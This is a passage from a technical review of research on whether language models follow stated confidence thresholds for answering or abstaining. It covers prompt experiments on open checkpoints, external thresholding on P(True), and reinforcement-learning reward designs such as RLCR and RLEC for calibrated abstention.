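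| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold requires more caution, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who compared only the prompts with and without the line could easily mistake the rise to 91% for evidence that the models were following the threshold.

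A model that already declines 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 has little room to decline more, but this can't fully explain why abstention rises so little at higher thresholds. Four of the additional models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between 0.5 and 0.9.

Other wording changes also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints declined 24% of questions when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties. They declined 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule, and 55% with a sentence that allowed "I don't know" but gave no threshold. Adding only a request for a short reply to the rule lowered abstention to 9%. Naming abstention as an option therefore seems to matter more than restricting the length of the reply, although the "I abstain" line did both.

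The checkpoints also failed the check on individual questions. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, each checkpoint made a set of decisions that no compliant model with fixed estimates could produce on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions. The released OLMo 3 had the highest share. Some of its reversals may be noise. In a separate test on 100 questions, Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt for each question, and OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of them. Many of its choices between answering and abstaining are apparently so close that any change to the prompt could reverse them. Moon's design also can't rule out that the threshold changes a model's estimates.

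With the "I abstain" line, impossible patterns fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. A model would produce this result if it declined nearly everything, or if it followed the threshold but assigned almost none of its answers at least a 50% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right. Declining all 483 was therefore better than answering them all, but many of the individual answers may still have been worth giving.

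### Supplying the probability

To test separately whether the checkpoints could compare a probability with $t$, Moon gave them the probability instead of having them estimate it. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", and the scoring rule. The model then chose between giving the answer and abstaining. A model that uses the 80% figure and follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9.

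Let $P_t(c)$ be the probability that the model chooses to give the answer when the stated chance is $c$ percent. The measure of responsiveness is

$$E = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{60,70,80,85\}} \bigl[P_{0.5}(c) - P_{0.9}(c)\bigr] \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{20,40,95\}} \bigl[P_{0.5}(c) - P_{0.9}(c)\bigr] .$$

The right decision changes between the two thresholds in the first group but not in the second, so subtracting the second group's result removes any general shift towards answering or abstaining. A model that applies the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on 50 questions.

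The measure somewhat penalises gradual responses. A model with its cut-offs in the right places but a gradual transition around them could score only 0.22. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the released OLMo 3, this point rose from 0.55 to 0.68 as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, about a third as far as it should have. For the released Tulu 3, it fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

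Some checkpoints may not have treated the stated probability as correct. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted it about equally with their own estimate of whether the answer was right, so a low score doesn't prove that they can't apply a threshold. The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied mostly on the stated probability, so they are the clearest cases of failing to apply the threshold.

The average score rose from 0.037 to 0.182 when the prompt left out the real question and described only "a quiz question" with a candidate answer. The Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51 on this version, so they could make part of the comparison in the abstract, but they hardly did so when the prompt included their own answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 even with a real question and answer, though Moon used only 20 questions for these two. As the table shows, neither changed its abstention much when it had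 to estimate the probability itself. A model that passes a test with supplied probabilities may therefore still not follow a threshold on an ordinary question.

### What the models can tell about their own answers

The small models do have some information about their own reliability. Moon showed each checkpoint its answer in a new chat, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "True", known as P(True). When a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher P(True) between 66% and 83% of the time, depending on the checkpoint, compared with 50% for an uninformative signal.

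The confidence models stated in words was much less informative. The released OLMo 3 stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, and the released Tulu 3 did so in 99%. Stated confidence also needs care as a test of compliance. At a threshold of 0.75, Tulu 3's decisions matched its stated confidence on 96% of questions, because it almost always stated more than 75% confidence and almost always answered. If those figures are its real estimates, Tulu 3 looks compliant and very overconfident. OLMo 3's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 34% of questions, because on 65% it stated more than 75% confidence and then declined to answer.

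Training on preferences made overconfidence worse on a separate multiple-choice test. In all four model families, the gap between the probability models gave their chosen option and their accuracy grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. But scores under the stated rule improved at the same stage, so the increase in overconfidence can't explain the poor scores by itself.

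Moon also asked whether the checkpoints declined the right questions. For every 100 questions declined, a checkpoint lost on average about seven more correct answers than it would have by declining the 100 answers with the lowest P(True), which suggests that its decisions left some self-knowledge unused. But the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints, and it shrank to about one more when Moon counted only questions on which the model's answer had stayed the same between prompts. Moon also made the comparison with P(IK), a related signal obtained by asking the model before it answers whether it knows the answer. The checkpoints lost about six fewer correct answers than they would have by declining the questions with the lowest P(IK).

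These comparisons depend on what counts as an abstention. The main grader, a language model, classified replies by their content. Under the stated rule, it classified 12.7% of replies as declaring an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% as not attempting an answer but not saying so there. In OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was of the second kind, so a simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions in those models.

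When the program graded the replies, the weak positive link between stated confidence and answering disappeared. The program was less reliable than the main grader. It agreed with Moon's checked labels on 84% of a random sample of replies, compared with 97% for the main grader. The main results held with both graders. All 12 checkpoints still scored below always-abstain at 0.75, and with the "I abstain" line, abstention still didn't increase as the threshold rose.

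### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model has a useful signal but doesn't compare it with $t$, a developer can make the comparison in ordinary code. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, measured P(True) for each answer, and used isotonic regression to convert it into an estimated chance of being right. This method fits a non-decreasing curve to a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The system then gave the answer only if the estimate exceeded $t$. Because the code applies the threshold, coverage can't rise as $t$ rises.

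The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. Gains are per question on the credit scale, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last column shows the gain from answering exactly the questions the model would get right.

| Threshold | Coverage, line / external | Accuracy on answered questions, line / external | Gain over always abstaining, line / external | Gain with perfect selection |
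|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +0.025 / +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +0.008 / +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / +0.001 | +0.047 |

At 0.5, the external threshold beat the line for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference was too small to establish, and at 0.9 both methods scored almost the same as declining every question. The share of the possible gain that the external threshold captured fell from about 39% at 0.5 to 10% at 0.75. The models' self-assessment could identify many answers that were more likely right than wrong, but few that were almost certain to be right.

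Most of the advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions. When Moon compared the questions answered under the line with an equal number chosen by P(True), the P(True) set was only slightly more accurate, and the difference could have been due to chance. The checkpoints therefore chose fairly well which questions to answer under the line, but answered far too few.

The conversion from P(True) to a probability didn't transfer reliably to other questions. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75. The system answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining, so only about 52% of its answers were right. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still scored 0.104 above always abstaining at a threshold of 0.5. The conversion only moves the cut-off, so it didn't change the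 ranking of the answers. An external threshold therefore solves the problem of applying the rule, but a developer still needs marked answers to questions like those the system will face.

### Confidence and instructed thresholds in larger models

The evidence that confidence affects abstention is stronger for larger models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as four-option multiple choice. They measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. Models had to answer at once, in most cases without writing out any reasoning.

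GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When the researchers let it abstain and advised caution, but gave no threshold, it declined to answer 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted these decisions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia. The decisions fitted a gradual cut-off centred on about 77% confidence.

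To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity while it answered. They calculated the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference. Abstention was about 28% without the change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, the researchers sorted questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the added signal may include a direct tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer.

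In the last part of the study, the prompt told models to estimate their chance of being right, without writing it down, and to answer only if it exceeded a threshold. The researchers varied this threshold from 0% to 100% and stated no points. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's decisions, from which one can calculate the threshold $T^*$ at which a model with confidence $C$ is equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving aside a separate adjustment for difficulty, and with everything in percent, the results for three of the models are

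$$T^*_{\text{GPT-4o}} = 1.80\,C - 97.6, \qquad T^*_{\text{Gemma}} = 0.66\,C + 1.0, \qquad T^*_{\text{DeepSeek}} = 1.05\,C - 8.5 .$$

A compliant model with accurate confidence estimates would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold equals its confidence ($T^* = C$). At 80% confidence, GPT-4o reached this point at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at about 54% and DeepSeek at about 76%. The researchers describe DeepSeek's figure as close to ideal. But these figures leave out the adjustment for difficulty, so they apply to questions that GPT-4o never got right. On a question of average difficulty, the published coefficients give about 62% for Gemma and 96% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then be too willing to answer, while GPT-4o would still be far too cautious.

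GPT-4o's caution is most obvious at low thresholds. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. A threshold that low never justifies abstaining on a four-option question, because a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. The prompt may partly explain the result. It described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice and mentioned no penalty for doing so, so asking could seem the better choice even when the model was fairly confident.

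The prompt's wording also mattered for Gemma. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect on its decisions. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions when no threshold was given. All four models studied responded to the threshold, but the researchers had chosen the models and prompts partly because they produced abstentions.

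### Credit for abstaining and the size of the penalty

Other researchers told models how answers would be scored but not what threshold the scoring implied. The six 2024 models tested by Wu and colleagues gained little from a stated penalty but did better when separate prompts asked for an answer, a confidence estimate and a decision. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test called RiskEval. As Moon summarises it, abstention barely changed as the stated penalty grew, and scores improved when the researchers applied a cut-off to the models' stated confidence afterwards. In both cases, models that had to make the whole decision at once didn't fully use the information they had.

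Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a prompt that combined a request for a confidence level, principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and the points for each outcome. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. By the general formula, the threshold is $(0.4+1)/(1+1) = 0.7$. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see which correct answers it had withheld.

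They report that the credit for abstaining affected decisions more than any other part of the prompt. Moon adds that it mattered far more than the penalty for errors. An ideal test-taker would also show some of this difference. With these point values, raising the credit by 0.1 moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75, while raising the penalty by 0.1 moves it only to about 0.714. Sensitivity to the credit is therefore evidence of a bias only if it is more than about 3.5 times the sensitivity to the penalty.

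The finding also seems to conflict with Moon's results. There, the threshold is the credit for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that a model may respond to whether abstaining earns any credit, and much less to how much. That would explain both results, but it would also mean that the model isn't following the rule.

The next table applies the same points to GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA. The last column is calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

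| Method | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Average points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 47% | −0.05 |
| Told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 78% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 65% | 0.34 |
| External cut-off on stated confidence, same coverage as I-CALM | 56% | 68% | 0.37 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0.40 |

GPT-5 mini scored much higher with the I-CALM prompt than with the question alone, but still lower than if it had always abstained, because its accuracy on the questions it answered was 65%, below the 70% threshold. It scored higher still with the plain instruction to admit uncertainty, although that instruction stated no points. But it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, so the plain instruction isn't better in general, since Zong and colleagues wanted to keep correct answers as well as avoid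 errors. On Llama 3 8B, the same instruction reduced coverage to 0.2%, much like the "I abstain" line in Moon's experiment.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity could also contain a signal to abstain that is too weak to change its reply. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no known answer and questions about a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention.

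This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Given a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time on average. But they also leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%).

The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. They found these components by gradually switching parts of the network off and on and observing which ones affected the decision. Earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and later layers countered it, often too weakly to bring about abstention. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

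These results support the idea that models fail to act on information they have, but they don't test whether models follow a stated threshold, because Nguyen and colleagues gave them none. Recognising that a question has no answer is also different from judging that an answer to an ordinary question has a 60% chance of being right. The classifier was fitted to labelled examples, as was Moon's external threshold, so part of its advantage may come from a better cut-off.

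### Model size and what remains untested

Larger models generally respond more to the threshold, though they often abstain at the wrong level. The clearest comparison is Moon's test with supplied probabilities, which included a larger and a smaller model from each of three families. The larger model scored higher each time: 0.25 against 0.01 for OLMo 2, 0.13 against 0.09 for OLMo 3, and 0.46 against 0.15 for Qwen3. Differences between studies are harder to attribute to size because Kumaran and colleagues used multiple choice and spelled out the comparison with the threshold step by step, whereas Moon required free-text answers and stated the rule much more briefly.

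A model can also score well without following the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question more than it would have by always abstaining, a better result than any of the 12 smaller checkpoints achieved. But its abstention rate fell from 40% to 37% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. It seems to have had a fixed level of caution that happened to suit these questions at 0.75.

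Models that behave very differently can also get similar scores. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the released OLMo 3 7B scored −0.36 at a threshold of 0.75. It declined 88% of the questions and answered the other 24 incorrectly. GPT-5 had a similar score, −0.31, in the *Nature* article's test on the full SimpleQA.

Moon's tests cover open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions. In a trial with only 100 questions, OLMo 3 Think, which reasons at length before replying, abstained 35% of the time at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody appears to have published the check on individual questions, or the test with supplied probabilities, for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.5. The same is true for newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, and for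 long answers, coding and work by AI agents.

The check on individual questions might need no new experiment for the four models in the SimpleQA study. Kalai and colleagues collected two replies to every question at each threshold. If they kept them, anyone could count how often a model declined a question at 0.5 but answered it at 0.9. Comparing the two replies at the same threshold would show how many of those reversals to expect by chance.

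## Training models on threshold scoring

Most of the models tested with a stated scoring rule followed it loosely at best, perhaps because their training never rewarded them for following one. Several groups have tried using the rule itself as the training signal. The results were good when the penalty was fixed, but mixed when one model had to adapt to many thresholds.

### Turning the score into a reward

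Reinforcement learning samples several replies to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. To train on threshold scoring, a developer replaces the usual right-or-wrong reward with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The developer can keep the threshold $t$ fixed, which teaches one level of caution, or aim for behavioural calibration by drawing a new $t$ for each question and stating it in the prompt.

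Training can only strengthen replies that the model produces. If the model never says "I don't know", training cannot reinforce abstaining, even though abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses points. Developers therefore usually add an instruction that permits the model to abstain.

### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call the fixed-penalty version Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which of five to seven people were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. They trained one copy of the model at each of six penalties, from 0 to 20 points, and kept the other settings nearly identical.

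The model trained with no penalty answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% of them wrong. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got less than 2% wrong. They declined about 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned more than a general reluctance to answer.

A second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The table shows three of the five models. The last three columns give each model's score per 100 problems at different penalties, calculated from the published rates.

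| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

At three of the five penalties, the model trained on that penalty did best, and neighbouring models came close at the other two. The model trained at a penalty of 10 was about as cautious as it should have been. It left about 28 more problems unanswered than the model trained at 1. Judging by the difference between the two, it would have got roughly 88% of those right, which is below the 91% threshold for answering at that penalty.

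These models sometimes abstain on questions they can answer. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a puzzle after each abstention, the model trained at a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% correct to 92.5%. It had often abstained because one attempt at the reasoning failed, and it succeeded on a later attempt.

### Collapse into always abstaining

The logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline every puzzle. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was declining 97% of even the easy puzzles around training step 80, but that rate fell to about 10% by step 300.

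A high penalty can easily lead a model to abstain on every puzzle. At a penalty of 20, answers must be right more than 95% of the time to break even. A weak model starts far below that, so its answers lose points on average, and abstaining on almost any puzzle improves its expected score. If abstentions increase faster than the model learns to tell easy puzzles from hard ones, every sampled reply is soon an abstention. All of them then score 0, so none scores above average and training has no reply to reinforce.

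Developers often add a second term to the objective that penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. One might expect this to pull a collapsing model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse why it may not. A one-question version shows the problem. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers, $v = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ their starting value, $m$ the average score of an answer and $\beta$ the weight on the drift penalty. Training then pushes $v$ with a force of

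$$s(1-s)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

Inside the bracket, a negative $m$ pushes the model towards abstaining and the drift term pulls it back. Both are multiplied by the factor outside, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that almost always abstains therefore gets only a very weak push back towards answering, even if answering would now earn points.

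Some theoretical work replaces the KL term with the squared distance between the old and new network weights, which is simpler to analyse. Che and colleagues find that this substitute makes collapse look harder than it is.

### One model told the threshold

Keeping a separate model for every penalty is impractical, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with the penalty stated in the prompt and drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models.

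Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a worse result with what they call explicit risk thresholding in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a study led from ByteDance. (Their first author is not the Wu of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*.) They took the prompt wording from the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, drew $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each question, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems.

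On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold $t$. It made fewer errors as training went on, but the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as $t$ rose. At $t=0$, where it should never refuse, it refused too often and often did worse than a model trained on plain right-or-wrong rewards. It had learned one general level of caution, much as if the penalty had been fixed. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once and switched to other methods. These were preliminary runs with one training algorithm, so they are weak evidence that the task is too hard.

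### Rewarding a stated probability

A developer can avoid the problem by training the model to report its chance of being right, and leaving the comparison with $t$ to ordinary code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that it is correct. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

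$$y - (q-y)^2 ,$$

which is the average threshold score derived earlier, doubled and shifted by a constant, so it too favours honest confidence and the likeliest answer.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic term in place of the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, which is better than the expected score of any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded rules can avoid this.

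Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under right-or-wrong rewards, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have a gap of 0.37. For a model trained and tested on maths problems, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

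On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training questions, the gap was 0.21. This is smaller than the ordinary model's 0.46, but still far too large to trust the result of applying a threshold of 0.9.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward differently, by averaging the threshold score over all values of $t$. With it, their 4-billion-parameter model reached 75.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 70.5% with ordinary training, and its calibration error fell from 0.223 to 0.032. Giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 filtered out errors more aggressively at strict thresholds but made the confidence figures less accurate.

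In the headline comparison, on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, the small model improved its ratio of right to wrong answers more than GPT-5 did when the threshold varied. This result is hard to interpret because each model's improvement is measured against its own ratio at $t=0$. GPT-5 got 68% of these problems right and the small model about 39%, so GPT-5 had far fewer errors to filter out.

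After the small model was trained only on maths, its calibration error on SimpleQA also fell, from 0.82 to 0.46. It got about 6% of those questions right, so an error of 0.46 means it was still very overconfident.

The researchers also tried a confidence signal that ordinary training already produces. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a second network called the critic learns to predict the reward of each reply. With right-or-wrong rewards, this amounts to predicting the chance of success. The critic had a lower calibration error than stated confidence on BeyondAIME (0.061 against 0.177) but a higher one on SimpleQA (0.665 against 0.459), so it seems to have learned something specific to maths.

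*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method for questions about retrieved documents, which builds confidence into the reward but leaves the model to decide whether to abstain. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other replies to the same question turned out. Abstaining earns about 0.44 points if the model also gave three answers and all were wrong, and loses 0.44 if all three were right. A correct answer earns up to 1 point and a wrong one loses at least 1. The effective threshold is therefore high on questions the model usually fails and low on questions it usually gets right, but users can't set it.

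### What RLEC changed

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, also partly from ByteDance, argue that explicit risk thresholding failed for a fixable reason. The earlier study had used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and converts each reward $R_i$ into

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. The larger $A_i$ is, the more training strengthens that reply.

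Suppose a group of eight responses contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. At a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer loses 1 point, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The wrong answers get $A = -1$ and the abstentions get $+1$. At a threshold of 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, but the average and the standard deviation also grow ninefold, so the values of $A$ are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the threshold's effect in any group with only two different rewards. Groups with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would keep some of that effect, but they were rare in training and became rarer.

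The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division, so a wrong answer in the example gets −0.5 at the lower threshold and −4.5 at the higher one. But the penalty now grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, so a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. At $b=0$, the rewards are those of the penalty scale. At $b=1$, they are $1-t$, 0 and $-t$, which is the credit scale with the always-abstain baseline subtracted. Training starts at $b=0$ for a strong signal and moves steadily to $b=1$ for stability.

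Two open base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, were trained on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 altered HotpotQA questions, with thresholds up to 0.9, and tested on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The smaller model did respond to the threshold, whereas results from the same study's rerun of explicit risk thresholding barely changed. However, 81% is below the 90% accuracy needed to break even at the strictest setting, so the smaller model's answers there lost points on average.

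The table below compares RLEC with ordinary right-or-wrong training and with RLCR. The researchers added an external cut-off at $t$ to RLCR. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below $t$. Scores are on the $b=1$ scale, where always abstaining scores 0, and are averaged over ten thresholds.

| Model | Training | Accuracy when always answering | Shortfall | Score, all questions | Score, SimpleQA Verified |
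|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | right or wrong | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 | −0.213 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 | −0.094 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 | −0.107 |
| 30B | right or wrong | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 | −0.309 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 | −0.311 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 | −0.132 |

RLEC barely reduces accuracy, and it scores better than RLCR on the larger model but worse on the smaller one. RLEC also allows finer control over abstention. On AIME problems, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, and it kept rising up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The RLCR model's stated confidence came only in steps of 10%, so an outside rule that applied a threshold to it would abstain on the same questions at 0.62 as at 0.68.

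The results on obscure facts are much weaker. On SimpleQA Verified, every method scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The 30B RLEC model's shortfall was 0.368, which works out to about 9% accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over the thresholds above 0. When it answers every question, it gets about 8% right. So its better score came from answering fewer questions, and it showed hardly any skill in choosing which ones to answer.

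The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, support the account of the lost signal. Restoring the division or holding $b$ at 1 throughout made the abstention curves for different thresholds overlap again, while $b=0$ separated them early but unsteadily. Yet He and colleagues report that test scores stayed broadly similar whichever $b$ they used. If a version that couldn't distinguish thresholds during training scores about as well as one that can, the average score is weak evidence of whether a model follows the threshold, and the abstention curves are better evidence.

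The division also can't explain every earlier failure. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their logic-puzzle models with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this step. If they used the same variant on MATH, something else made their single model respond so weakly.

### Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3

Moon tried to teach the threshold with supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. The training set paired 2,276 trivia questions with the reply that OLMo 3 7B should give under each rule. With no rule, or at $t=0$, the model should always answer. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it should answer only if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold. P(True) is the chance that an answer is right, estimated from the model's own check of that answer.

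The fine-tuned model answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9, the two thresholds used in training. At unseen thresholds, it answered 17% at 0.3, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. It therefore answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although lowering the threshold should never reduce the number of answers. Moon suggests that the model may have failed to interpolate between the two training thresholds, one of which meant "almost always abstain", since only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer at 0.9.

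How often the model abstained also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Placing "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%. When the prompt stated the rule as penalties equivalent to thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, the model answered 32% to 42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

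Training on four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) partly fixed this. Coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the model scored higher than always abstaining would at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.75 it still only matched always abstaining, and the line about short replies still brought coverage back up to 93%. This was a single run that also used 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

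Qwen2.5-7B did better with the original two-threshold training, scoring 0.088 on the penalty scale at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before training. The failure on OLMo 3 therefore doesn't show that training fails in general. It does suggest an easy way to check any model that seems to have learned the rule, including RLEC's, which is to add a harmless sentence to the prompt and see whether the model still abstains.

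### Training the decision or selecting answers afterwards

On OLMo 3, applying the threshold to P(True) outside the model, as in Moon's earlier tests, worked better than letting the fine-tuned model decide. At a threshold of 0.75, the external method scored 0.036 on the penalty scale, compared with about 0.004 for the fine-tuned model. At that threshold, the external method scored below zero when recalibrated on only 100 marked answers, but above zero with 200.

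Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. They also kept the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy as a selector, which reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Code then releases the answer if this estimate exceeds $t$. The table gives averages over three training runs and two thresholds not used in the reinforcement learning, 0.65 and 0.85. Scores are on the scale where a wrong answer loses $t$ and always abstaining earns 0.

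| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty fixed | −0.027 | 46% | 31% | −0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty follows the threshold | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Original model's P(True), calibrated | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
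| Learned selector | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 |

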